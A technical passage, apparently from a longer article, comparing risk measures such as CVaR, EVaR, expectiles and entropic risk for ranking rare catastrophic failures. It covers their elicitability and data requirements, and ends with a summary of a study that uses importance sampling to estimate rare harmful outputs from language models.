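| Cap on each factor (CVaR) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 156 | 315 | 996 |
| Kullback–Leibler (EVaR) | 100 | 344 | 748 | 5,741 |

B's EVaR can be calculated by hand. B has only two outcomes, so an altered distribution is described by one number, the new chance of failure q. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, derives the equation for such two-outcome cases. Setting the divergence equal to the budget gives

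q ln(q/0.001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.999) = 4.605.

The left side is 4.22 at q = 0.7 and 5.03 at q = 0.8. The solution is q = 0.7483, where the two terms are 4.952 and −0.347. Failure causes a loss of 1,000, so the highest average loss is 748.3. The original definition gives the same answer. At θ = 0.008, the average exponential is 0.999 + 0.001 × e⁸ = 3.980. Dividing by α gives 398.0, whose logarithm is 5.986, and 5.986/0.008 = 748.3.

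For all four controllers, the chi-squared score is the mean plus √99 (about 9.95) standard deviations. For losses in general, this is an upper limit, because reaching it may require negative probabilities.

Scores never decrease down a column of the table, and the same is true for any other loss, because each budget allows everything that the one above it allows. If no factor exceeds 100, the average squared factor is at most 100, so the chi-squared divergence is at most 99. A chi-squared divergence of at most 99 means that the average factor under the altered probabilities is at most 100. The average logarithm of the factor can't exceed the logarithm of its average, so the KL divergence is at most ln 100.

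### How quickly the rare-event weight shrinks

The rare-event weight g(p), the highest probability that a budget allows for an event of original probability p, is 100p under CVaR's cap for p up to 1%. Under the chi-squared budget, raising the event's probability to q costs (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to 99 gives

g(p) = p + √(99p(1 − p)),

which is close to 9.95√p when p is small.

The KL equation has no such simple solution, but moving the terms that contain only q to the right-hand side shows how the weight behaves. For small p it becomes

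q · ln(1/p) ≈ ln(1/α) + h(q), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The term h(q) is always between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). At α = 1%, g(p) is therefore between about 4.6/ln(1/p) and 5.3/ln(1/p). As p falls, the three weights shrink in proportion to p, √p and 1/ln(1/p) respectively.

These rates determine how much an engineer can lower a failure's score by making it rarer. Halving the score of a sufficiently rare failure requires making it twice as rare under CVaR and about four times as rare under the chi-squared budget. Under EVaR, C's failure would have to become about 7,500 times rarer. Halving the size of the loss would halve the score under all three.

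Fröhlich and Williamson prove in general that if every factor z has a finite penalty, g(p)/p grows without limit as p falls, so scores in the rarity test never level off. If the penalty becomes infinite at some factor, as it does for CVaR, the scores do level off. The same division separates unbounded from bounded spectra.

### Choosing a reference tail

Fröhlich and Williamson call the weight g the fundamental function and interpret it through its reciprocal. If the agency accepts scores up to 100, the largest loss it accepts at probability p is 100/g(p).

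| Chance of the loss | CVaR | Chi-squared | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 317 | 134 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,004 | 174 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 10,049 | 262 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 318,000 | 401 |

Each column can be read as the quantiles of a reference tail, the heaviest tail that the score limit could permit. The chance of exceeding a level x in this tail shrinks like 1/x under CVaR, like 1/x² under the chi-squared budget, and exponentially under EVaR.

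Fröhlich and Williamson propose working in the opposite direction. A designer first chooses the reference tail, takes the reciprocal of its quantiles as g, and builds a risk measure with those weights. The reference tail cannot be heavier than CVaR's, because g would then shrink faster than p. Power-law tails of different steepness give a range of measures, including one equivalent to the chi-squared measure up to constant factors.

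The reference tail fixes the scores of A, B and C, but it only limits D's score to a range, because D has two sizes of loss. Fröhlich and Williamson show that the spectral measure always gives the highest score among coherent measures with a given g, and give a formula for the lowest. With EVaR's weights, D must score between 344.4 and 359.3, and EVaR gives it 344.5, almost the minimum. Delbaen proves that EVaR is not comonotonic additive, so it cannot be spectral, and that the spectral measure with the same weights is the closest spectral measure that never falls below EVaR.

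EVaR's reference tail allows a one-in-a-billion loss to be only four times as large as a loss that occurs in 1% of runs. Distrusting the estimates is a reason to allow larger factors for C than for A, but EVaR at 1% evaluates C as though it failed in 57% of runs. An engineer who had seen one failure in 10,000 runs could not believe the estimate was that wrong. A budget this large therefore has to be justified by an attitude to catastrophe rather than by doubt about the probabilities.

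### Infinite scores for heavy tails

EVaR is finite only if the average of exp(θX) is finite for at least one positive θ. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler consider this condition broad enough for most practical situations, since normal and exponential losses meet it. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* derives explicit formulas for the exponential, gamma, Poisson and several other distributions. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 has an EVaR of about 7.6 at 1%, compared with a CVaR of 5.6.

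Any heavier tail makes EVaR infinite. For example, a loss that exceeds each level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³ has a mean of 1.5 and a CVaR at 1% of about 7. Moving a probability q onto losses above x multiplies their probability by about qx³, which uses roughly 3q · ln x of the budget for large x. A budget of 4.6 therefore allows q to be about 1.5/ln x. This contributes at least 1.5x/ln x to the average loss, which grows without limit as x increases. EVaR is also infinite for log-normal losses, even though all their moments are finite.

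Fröhlich and Williamson interpret an infinite score as a judgement that the risk is unbearable, so that no certain gain could compensate for it. But infinite scores are not much use for ranking. Two controllers with heavy-tailed losses both score infinity even if one fails a thousand times as often, and both rank below a controller that loses a million on every run. The problem can't be detected from a sample of observed losses, because the largest loss in a sample is always finite.

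One remedy is to cap the harm scale, which makes every score finite, but the cap can then determine the score. For the loss with the 1/x³ tail, EVaR is at least 249 with a cap of 1,000 and at least 120,000 with a cap of a million, while the mean barely changes with either cap. A cap is easier to defend if the harm has a real maximum, such as the total value of the property at risk, than if someone chose the cap to keep the scores finite.

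The other remedy is to use a different divergence. The chi-squared budget gives the same loss a score of at most 10.1, because its score is finite whenever the variance is. If the tail shrinks like 1/x², the variance and the chi-squared score are both infinite, although CVaR is still 20. Fröhlich and Williamson's power-law references include measures that remain finite for such tails and still separate B from C. To choose among them, a designer has to decide how heavy the tail of the real losses might be.

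## Do expectiles separate severe from catastrophic failures?

An expectile is an average in which each loss above the result counts β times as much as each loss below it, for a factor β that the user chooses. With β = 100, the expectiles of controllers A, B and C are about 50, 91 and 99, so rarer and larger failures rank as worse, but the scores soon level off. D scores exactly the same as A, about 50, although its worst failure is 4.6 times as large. Expectiles are attractive mainly because they are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that are elicitable, which means that we can tell from observed losses alone which of two forecasts of the measure is better.

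### A mean with unequal errors

The ordinary mean is the number m that minimises the average squared error, E[(X − m)²]. Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987 by giving errors above and below m different weights. The τ-expectile is the m that minimises

τ · E[max(X − m, 0)²] + (1 − τ) · E[max(m − X, 0)²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance condition for the expectile e:

β · E[max(X − e, 0)] = E[max(e − X, 0)], where β = τ/(1 − τ).

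As e rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so only one value of e satisfies the condition. Setting β = 1 gives the mean, and β = 100 corresponds to τ ≈ 0.99. If a robot's owner sets aside e euros before every run, most runs leave some money over and a few need more than e. The expectile is the reserve at which the average amount left over is β times the average amount missing.

The condition also gives a short proof of subadditivity. Let ℓ(z) be βz when z is positive and z when it is negative, so that the condition becomes E[ℓ(X − e)] = 0. If β is at least 1, ℓ(z) is the larger of z and βz, so ℓ(y + z) ≤ ℓ(y) + ℓ(z). Let e and f be the expectiles of X and Y. Then E[ℓ(X + Y − e − f)] ≤ 0, so the expectile of X + Y is at most e + f. *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) confirms that expectiles satisfy the other three axioms for every τ, and that they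 are subadditive, and so coherent, exactly when τ is at least ½.

### Multiplying the odds of failure

For a loss of 1 with probability p, the balance condition is βp(1 − e) = (1 − p)e, so the rare-event weight is

g(p) = βp/(βp + 1 − p).

This weight multiplies the odds of failure by β. Controller A's odds of failing on a given run are 1 to 99. With β = 100 they become 100 to 99, a chance of just over 50%, and A scores 50.25. *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (Delbaen, 2013) derives a weight of the same form, but its printed formula for losses attaches β to the wrong term in the denominator and would give A a score of about 1.

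| β | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 230 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 418 | 909 | 5,000 |

Expectiles pass the rarity test for every β above 1, but only weakly, because the ratio g(p)/p approaches β as p falls and never exceeds it. A controller with a mean loss of 1 that never makes a gain therefore scores at most β, however large its worst loss. At β = 100, going from B to C raises the score by only 8 points, and an even rarer harm with the same mean can add at most one more point.

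Raising β separates the rarer harms but compresses the scores of the more frequent ones, much as a smaller tail fraction does for CVaR. At β = 10,000, A scores 99 and a controller that loses 100 on every run scores 100. At β = 100, they score 50 and 100, whereas CVaR at 1% gives both 100. Under the odds formula, greater frequency always raises the score, which is an advantage over CVaR.

Delbaen describes the altered probabilities behind these scores. CVaR caps the factor by which any probability may grow, while an expectile requires the largest factor to be at most β times the smallest. For controller A at β = 100, the expectile multiplies the probability of failure by 50.25 and the probability of a harmless run by 0.5025. Because the factors average 1, the smallest is at most 1 and the largest is at most β. The expectile therefore never exceeds CVaR at a tail fraction of 1/β. As with the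 power spectrum, replacing CVaR at 1% with the expectile at β = 100 would improve the ranking of the controllers but would not make an acceptance limit any stricter.

The smallest factor is also at least 1/β, so every outcome has some weight and any reduction in harm lowers the score. For the controller that loses 100 in 1% of runs and 5 in another 10%, removing the losses of 5 lowers the expectile from 50.50 to 50.25.

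### Why A and D tie

At β = 100, controllers A and D both have an expectile of 50.25. All of D's losses are above that value, and D's average excess over it is 0.9% of 9.75 plus 0.1% of 409.75, or about 0.497. A's average excess is 1% of 49.75, which is the same. Both controllers finish 99% of runs without loss, so the other side of the balance condition is also the same.

The tie is an instance of a general rule. If the losses in X change only in runs where X exceeds its expectile e, the expectile stays the same as long as the average loss over those runs is unchanged and none of those losses falls below e. The average excess does not change, because each excess is the loss minus e. The average shortfall does not change either, because the runs at or below e are the same. So e still satisfies the balance condition, and since only one value can, e is the expectile of the new distribution.

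CVaR gives equal weight to all losses beyond its quantile, and the expectile does the same for losses above its own value. The two measures give different results on the rarity test because these thresholds differ. Changing A into B moves no loss below A's VaR of 0, but it makes nine tenths of the failures harmless, which moves them below A's expectile of 50.25. The average excess above 50.25 rises from about 0.50 to 0.95, so the expectile has to rise to restore the balance.

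A larger β can raise the threshold above some of the losses. A and D tie until β reaches 148.5, where both score 60, the size of D's smaller loss. At β = 1,000, A scores 91 and D scores 230. But ties still occur when losses differ only above the new threshold. If D's loss of 460 becomes an even chance of 240 or 680, D's score at β = 1,000 does not change, because both new losses are above 230. No choice of β separates every pair of this kind, and a designer who does not know how large the failures might be cannot tell in advance which pairs will tie.

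This is also why expectiles are not spectral. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) states that no expectile with τ between ½ and 1 is comonotonic additive. D's loss has two parts that rise together, 60 in every failure and a further 400 in a tenth of them. At β = 100, the expectile scores these parts at 30.2 and 36.4, or 66.5 in total, but it scores D at 50.25. Delbaen proves that the spectral measure with the same rare-event weights, which scores D at 66.5, is the smallest comonotonic measure that never falls below the expectile. No coherent, law-invariant measure scores D below A, so the expectile gives D the lowest possible score among those that share these weights.

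### A different mixture for each controller

Drapeau and Tadese (2024), in *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall*, write the expectile as a maximum over mixtures of the mean and CVaR. In terms of the tail fraction s, their formula is

e = max over s of { (E[X] + (β − 1)s · CVaR_s(X)) / (1 + (β − 1)s) }.

Each tail fraction s gives one mixture of CVaR and the mean, and CVaR's weight grows with s. For A at β = 100, the mixture is largest at s = 1%, with a weight of 0.4975 on a CVaR of 100 and 0.5025 on a mean of 1. For C, it is largest at s = 0.01%, where CVaR is 10,000 but has a weight of only 0.0098.

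The best tail fraction is the chance that a loss exceeds the expectile, which explains the results of both tests. D has the same mean and the same CVaR at 1% as A. Using a tail fraction of 0.1% instead would raise D's CVaR to 460 but reduce the weight on CVaR to 0.09, giving a mixture of 42. At β = 1,000, the CVaR at 0.1% has a weight of about half, and this tail fraction gives the higher mixture of the two, 230. The expectile is the highest-scoring mixture for each distribution, whereas a spectral measure uses the same mixture for all of them.

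Because the maximum is at least as large as any one mixture, every tail fraction provides a lower bound. Drapeau and Tadese also prove an upper bound. Let CVaR be the value at a tail fraction of 1 − τ, which is about 0.99% for β = 100. Then

½(1 − 1/β) · CVaR + ½(1 + 1/β) · E[X] ≤ e ≤ (1 − 1/β) · CVaR + (1/β) · E[X].

The upper bound is the smallest mixture of two CVaRs that is never below the expectile, provided that outcomes are fine-grained enough.

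The upper bound equals twice the lower bound, minus the mean. So if two controllers have the same CVaR at this tail fraction and the same non-negative mean, their expectiles can differ by a factor of at most two. A and C come close to this maximum, with CVaRs of 100 and 101 and expectiles of 50 and 99. This is a severe restriction for anyone who wants to penalise catastrophes, because once CVaR and the mean are fixed, other differences in how the harm is distributed can at most double the score.

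Heavy-tailed losses often score in the lower part of this range. For example, if a loss exceeds each level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x², EVaR and the proportional-hazards measure are both infinite, but the balance condition gives an expectile of exactly e = 1 + √β. This is 11 at β = 100, compared with a CVaR of 20 at 1%. Drapeau and Tadese derive the limiting ratio of the expectile to CVaR for power-law tails, which is exactly one half for a tail with this exponent. An expectile is finite whenever the mean is, so it can still rank systems that exponential measures score as infinite.

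The same level τ also means different things for different measures. Daouia and Stupfler (2025), in *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, compute several measures for losses from 166 storms in China, US tornado losses and two series of financial returns. At the same τ, the sample expectile was generally the lowest, below even the quantile. They conclude that comparing the measures meaningfully requires a different level for each. An agency that replaced CVaR at 1% with the 99% expectile and kept the same numerical limit would accept machines that are more dangerous.

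Daouia and Stupfler also discuss an expectile-based form of expected shortfall, which averages the expectiles at all levels from τ up to 1. It is coherent, and because β grows without limit as the level approaches 1, the average includes expectiles that separate A from D. With τ = 0.99, controller A scores 69, D scores 112, B scores 239 and C scores 461. The scores no longer level off as harms become rarer, although each tenfold step adds only about 230 points. This measure passes both tests but lacks the statistical property that makes a single expectile attractive.

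### Forecasts that observed losses can rank

Suppose two teams forecast the risk of a controller, and an agency wants to know which team is more accurate. The agency observes the losses but never the true value of the risk measure. It can choose a scoring function S(x, y), the penalty for forecasting x when the loss is y, and compare the teams' average penalties. The function is strictly consistent for a risk measure if only the measure's true value minimizes the expected penalty. A measure is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function.

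Expectiles are elicitable almost by construction, because the asymmetric squared error that defines them is strictly consistent for them, just as squared error is for the mean. *Expectile Quadrangle and Applications* (2023) describes this property as especially useful for forecasting and for backtesting, the comparison of past forecasts with actual losses. This property also lets a learning algorithm estimate an expectile by changing only its loss function, as Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024) do in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*.

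*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) cites a simulation by Tilmann Gneiting in which unsuitable scoring functions ranked skilful forecasts below a forecast of no change.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that CVaR has no strictly consistent scoring function. The proof uses a necessary condition due to Kent Osband. If an elicitable measure has the same value t for two distributions, it must also have the value t for any mixture of them, because the expected penalty under the mixture is an average of two expected penalties that are both lowest at t.

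CVaR breaks this condition. At α = 1%, controller B has a CVaR of 100, and so does a controller that loses 100 on every run. If a coin toss before each run decides which of the two operates the machine, the machine loses 1,000 in 0.05% of runs and 100 in half of all runs. Its worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.05% that lose 1,000 and 0.95% that lose 100, so its CVaR is 145.

An agency with a CVaR limit of 100 would therefore accept each controller but reject the coin toss between them. Drapeau and Tadese point out that this cannot happen with expectiles. The balance condition concerns averages over runs, so if it holds at the same e for both controllers, it also holds for any random mixture of them.

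Ziegel proves that the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure, and that expectiles with β of at least 1 are the only elicitable measures that are coherent and law invariant. The proof begins with distributions that have only two possible losses. For these, Osband's condition forces the measure to multiply the odds of the larger loss by the same factor at every probability, as an expectile does.

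Expectiles are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that are elicitable, and every expectile ignores a mean-preserving spread that lies wholly above it. So no coherent, law-invariant measure can both be elicitable and always score such a spread as worse. The entropic measure does both, because it is a transformed mean of exponentiated losses, but it is not coherent.

### Scoring CVaR together with its quantile

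CVaR becomes elicitable if each team also forecasts VaR. Ziegel left this possibility open in 2013. According to Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, Acerbi and Székely established it under restrictive conditions in 2014, and Fissler and Ziegel proved it in general in 2016. For a forecast v of VaR and a positive forecast c of CVaR, one suitable penalty from their family is

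ln c + (v + max(y − v, 0)/α)/c.

The average of the expression in brackets is the owner's expected cost in Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula. This cost is lowest when v is VaR, where it equals CVaR. The average penalty then becomes ln c + CVaR/c, which is lowest when c equals CVaR. A forecast of CVaR alone is not enough because the penalty also needs a threshold beyond which to average the losses.

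Joint scoring weakens the case for choosing expectiles over CVaR. Daouia and Stupfler note that spectral measures in general are jointly elicitable with quantiles, so they can be backtested even though they are not individually elicitable. Ziegel suggests that each team could instead forecast the whole loss distribution and the agency could score that forecast, weighting the tail more heavily if necessary. The agency can then compute any risk measure from the better-scoring forecast, including measures that separate A from D.

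Fissler and colleagues extend joint scoring to the tail expectile, which is the expectile of the worst α share of outcomes. With α = 1% and β = 10, it is 100 for A, 271 for D, 526 for B and 917 for C. Every failure of A causes the same loss, so its tail expectile is exactly 100, and any spread around that loss must put some losses below 100. The measure is coherent and passes both tests, but a spread that lies wholly above its value does not change it.

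### Scores before the first failure

With a consistent scoring function, the correct forecast is guaranteed to have the lowest penalty only on average. Suppose one team correctly forecasts C's expectile as 99 at β = 100, while another forecasts 0 because it thinks C never fails. Under the asymmetric squared error, the first team's penalty on each harmless run is about 9,800 and the second's is zero. When C does fail, the second team's penalty is larger by about 197 million, which outweighs the first team's penalties from about 20,000 harmless runs.

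But C has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, and until it fails, the team that believes C is harmless has the better record. For A, the chance of no failure falls to 37% after only 100 runs. The joint score for CVaR has the same problem, because a forecast close to zero also does well until the first failure.

More runs would eventually expose the team that expects no failures, but they would not reveal every error. At β = 100, a team that thinks each of D's failures causes a loss of 100 forecasts 50.25, and so does a team that knows about the loss of 460. The two teams therefore receive the same penalty on every run.

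## How much data do these rankings need?

An engineer who ranks controllers by their rare harms from test results alone needs enough runs to see those harms happen. Controller C has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without failing, and if it does, every measure scores it 0, as if it were harmless. The measures that separate C most sharply from A can also have the largest errors when a test misses a failure. For the entropic measure, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the harm.

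### The first failure

A score computed from a sample is based on the observed runs as if they were the whole distribution. Coherent measures multiply each outcome's probability by a weight, so an outcome that never occurred in the sample stays at probability zero. The entropic measure exponentiates losses, so it can't reflect a large loss that isn't in the sample. None of these measures can account for a harm that the engineer has neither observed nor included in a model.

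The table gives C's score after 10,000 test runs, depending on how many failures the engineer happens to see.

| Failures seen | Chance | CVaR at 1% | Proportional hazards | EVaR at 1% | Entropic, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 100 | 5,741 | 9,079 |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 141 | 6,187 | 9,148 |
| 3 | 6% | 300 | 173 | 6,477 | 9,189 |

A sample with one failure gives the correct scores because it matches C's true frequency. CVaR rises in proportion to the number of failures, so chance variation in that number changes it a great deal. EVaR and the entropic measure jump at the first failure and then barely move, so they are not very sensitive to errors in the frequency of a known failure. But if the sample misses the failure entirely, they can be wrong by almost the full size of the loss.

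For the entropic measure, one failure of size L in n runs gives an estimate of about L − ln(n)/θ, provided the loss is well above its turning point. If C fails once in its first 1,000 runs, the estimate is 9,309. That is only 230 too high, although the observed frequency is ten times the true one. But the first 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of containing no failure, in which case the estimate is 0.

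Short tests therefore tend to reverse the ranking in the rarity test. In 1,000 runs each, A will probably fail about ten times, B once or not at all, and C not at all, so C looks safest on the sample scores.

If a controller completes n independent runs without failing, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failure-free runs, this limit is 0.03%, the frequency in the last row of the table. An engineer who can also cap the possible loss at L can report L · g(3/n) as a cautious score. For those 10,000 runs, the score is 3% of L under CVaR, 1.7% under proportional hazards and 65% under EVaR. Reducing it to 0.1% of L takes 300,000 failure-free runs under CVaR and 3 million under proportional hazards. Under EVaR, even 10% of L takes almost 10²² failure-free runs.

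### Why sensitivity costs data

Suppose a test misses a failure that has probability p and causes a loss of L. By subadditivity, a coherent score computed without that failure is too low by at most L · g(p). The missed failure adds pL to the mean loss. CVaR at 1% is too low by at most 100 times that amount, and a spectral score with a bounded spectrum φ is too low by at most φ(1) times that amount. If an engineer can argue that unseen failures add no more than 0.1 to the mean loss, CVaR at 1% is at most 10 too low, however rare and large those failures are.

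There is no such limit when g(p) shrinks more slowly than p. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000 adds 0.1 to the mean and up to 100 to the proportional-hazards score. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 million also adds 0.1 to the mean but can add about 3,200 to the score.

The error has no limit under the same condition that keeps a measure's scores growing in the rarity test. So no coherent measure can both keep separating ever rarer harms with the same mean and limit the error from missing them. Bounded measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the factor of 100 is large and the argument that unseen failures add little to the mean has to come from outside the test runs.

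### The exponential factor

The data requirement is clearest for the entropic measure, where researchers have proved how many samples a program needs to learn a good decision rule. In their setting, a system moves between a finite number of states, and the program chooses an action at each step. The results are for rewards, but they also apply to losses whose totals vary over the same range. In every result, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

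Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, proved the first such bounds for a version that discounts future rewards and applies the entropic measure again at every step. They assume the program can sample from a simulator at any state and action. In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least as fast as exp(θR), and the number their method needs grows at most as fast as exp(2θR). Without risk aversion, the corresponding factor is R³. With R = 10 and θ = 1, exp(θR) is about 22,000, exp(2θR) is about 485 million, and R³ is 1,000.

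*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies a program that has to play through whole episodes because it cannot restart from a state of its choice. The proof of the lower bound shows where the exponential comes from. For a risk-averse program, it uses a problem in which failure occurs with probability about exp(−θR), the turning point for a loss of size R. One action at one moment slightly changes that probability. The program has to experience failures to find that action, and a failure occurs about once every exp(θR) episodes.

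They also give an algorithm whose exponent matches the lower bound, and attribute the extra factor in earlier work to loose bounds on the exponentials. A short calculation makes this plausible. The program has to estimate the average of exp(θX), which ranges from 1 to exp(θR). An error bound that uses only this range includes the square of the maximum, exp(2θR). But the variance is at most the average times the maximum, so dividing it by the square of the average leaves at most exp(θR). A bound based on the variance therefore removes one factor of exp(θR).

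Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the same reduction in the discounted setting by analysing Mortensen and Talebi's existing method more carefully. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a power of the effective horizon rather than an exponential.

At θ = 0.01, exp(θR) is 2.7 if losses can reach 100, about 22,000 if they can reach 1,000, and about 3 × 10⁴³ if they can reach 10,000. The last figure is roughly the number of runs needed to rule out every failure of that size that would matter, though assessing C takes far fewer, since 30,000 runs have a 95% chance of including one of its failures. A loss of 10,000 with a probability of 4 in 10⁴⁴ raises the score of an otherwise harmless controller from 0 to about 70. No test programme could rule out such a loss, so a low entropic score for a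 system capable of losses that large always depends on assumptions about what the system can do.

### CVaR with heavy tails

CVaR has no exponential factor, but *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002) showed that CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, needs a larger sample than VaR, the quantile it replaced, for the same accuracy. If a loss exceeds each level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³, the standard large-sample formulas imply that estimating CVaR at 1% takes about four times as many runs as estimating VaR to the same relative accuracy. The ratio grows with heavier tails, without limit as the tail approaches 1/x², where the variance becomes infinite.

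Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, cover losses with infinite variance. They assume that losses are never negative and that the average of X^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. For n independent runs, they state that the sample CVaR exceeds the true one by at most

(2/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (ln(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

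with probability at least 1 − δ. If the variance is finite, λ can be 1, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. It takes eight times as many at λ = ½ and about 2,000 times as many at λ = 0.1. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on n in the worst case. The factor 1/α means that averaging over the worst 0.1% instead of the worst 1% makes the bound ten times wider.

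The formula's dependence on δ is too optimistic for the ordinary sample CVaR. For example, suppose a controller loses L with probability one in a million, and an engineer runs it 10,000 times. The engineer has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, in which case the sample CVaR at 1% is at least L/100, although the true value is L/10,000. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.5%, the formula bounds the error at about L/200, but an error about twice that large occurs with twice that probability. This does not affect the dependence on n.

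Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse a version that avoids this problem by capping each loss at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). However, the cap can understate rare catastrophes. With 1,000 runs and λ = 1, it would count C's loss of 10,000 as about 3,160.

Another of their methods protects against corrupted records by dividing the runs into blocks, estimating the risk from each block and taking the median. If C fails once in 10,000 runs, only one block contains the failure, so the median is 0. An analyst may want this result if they suspect the extreme record is an error, but for a controller like C, that record is the only evidence of danger.

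They also show that the ranking itself can be fragile. They construct pairs of options in which one has a strictly lower true CVaR, yet adding or removing a single observation can reverse their order in the sample. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only slowly with the sample size n. If X^1.5 has a finite average but no higher power of X does, this probability falls no faster than about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

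### Extending the tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory estimates losses rarer than any in the sample by assuming that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. Davison, Padoan and Stupfler apply it to expectiles in *Tail risk inference via expectiles in heavy-tailed time series* (2021). They assume that far out in the tail, the chance of a loss exceeding x shrinks roughly like x^(−1/γ), where the tail index γ is larger for heavier tails. For example, if the chance shrinks like 1/x³, γ is one third.

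Suppose an engineer has 2,500 observed losses and wants the 99.95% expectile, but the top 0.05% of the sample is only about one observation. The engineer first picks the k largest losses to represent the tail, say k = 100. The Hill estimator then gives the tail index γ by dividing each of these losses by the 101st largest, taking the logarithms and averaging them. Next, the engineer calculates the 96% expectile directly from the data, since 4% of the sample is enough for a stable estimate. The target level leaves 0.05% above it, which is 80 times smaller than 4%, so the last step multiplies the 96% expectile by 80^γ.

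The multiplier is 4.3 with γ = ⅓ and 5.8 with γ = 0.4. For independent data, the relative standard error of the result is about γ · ln(80)/√k, or 15% here. Extrapolating to a tail fraction of one in a million would raise it to 35%. These figures assume the power law is right.

Losses that cluster in time contain less information than independent ones. Davison and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 2,500 observations from each of four time-series models. Their confidence intervals, which allow for dependence, included the true expectile much more often than intervals that assumed independence. Davison's intervals performed well when k was between 50 and 200. The same concern applies to test runs that share weather or a software version.

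Distortion measures, also called Wang risk measures, can use the same extrapolation when applied inside the worst α share. With an exact power-law tail, CVaR is VaR divided by 1 − γ, and the proportional-hazards measure inside the tail is VaR divided by 1 − 2γ. The second is far more sensitive to an error in the tail index γ. The table compares two machines whose VaR at 1% is known exactly. With k = 100, the standard error of the second machine's tail index is 0.04, and the last two rows show an error of that size in each direction.

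| | VaR at 1% | γ | CVaR at 1% | Proportional hazards within the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 10 | 0.35 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Second machine | 8 | 0.40 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Second machine, index too low | 8 | 0.36 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| Second machine, index too high | 8 | 0.44 | 14.3 | 66.7 |

CVaR ranks the first machine as worse in every case. The proportional-hazards measure correctly ranks the second as worse, but an ordinary underestimate of the second machine's tail index reverses the order. If the estimate reached 0.5, the score would be infinite. Extrapolation doesn't help with EVaR or the entropic measure, because both are infinite for every power-law tail.

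The method also needs moderate failures that resemble the extreme ones. D's loss of 460 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the largest losses in the sample are all 60, so the Hill estimate is zero and the extrapolated loss stays at 60 however far the engineer extends the tail. C provides no losses to extrapolate from until it fails. If a catastrophe has a different cause from everyday failures, data on everyday failures provide little information about it.

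### Making rare outputs common

Engineers can sometimes sample rare harms deliberately and then correct their estimates to account for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method, called importance sampling, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate the probability that a language model will give a harmful answer to a given question. A model generates text at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

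Researchers first build an unsafe version of the model by subtracting its average internal activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, then adding the difference to its activations while it generates text. They sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose half of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as probable under the unsafe version. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answer.

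If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' word probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first part of an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

They tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, so they would have been rated equally safe. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around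 one in 10,000.

The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. An event with probability one in 10,000, like C's failure, appears on average once in 10,000 ordinary samples. At that sample size, even an observed rate of 0.1% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling produced no harmful answer, so their check doesn't cover the rarest cases. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could verify. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, a finite sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

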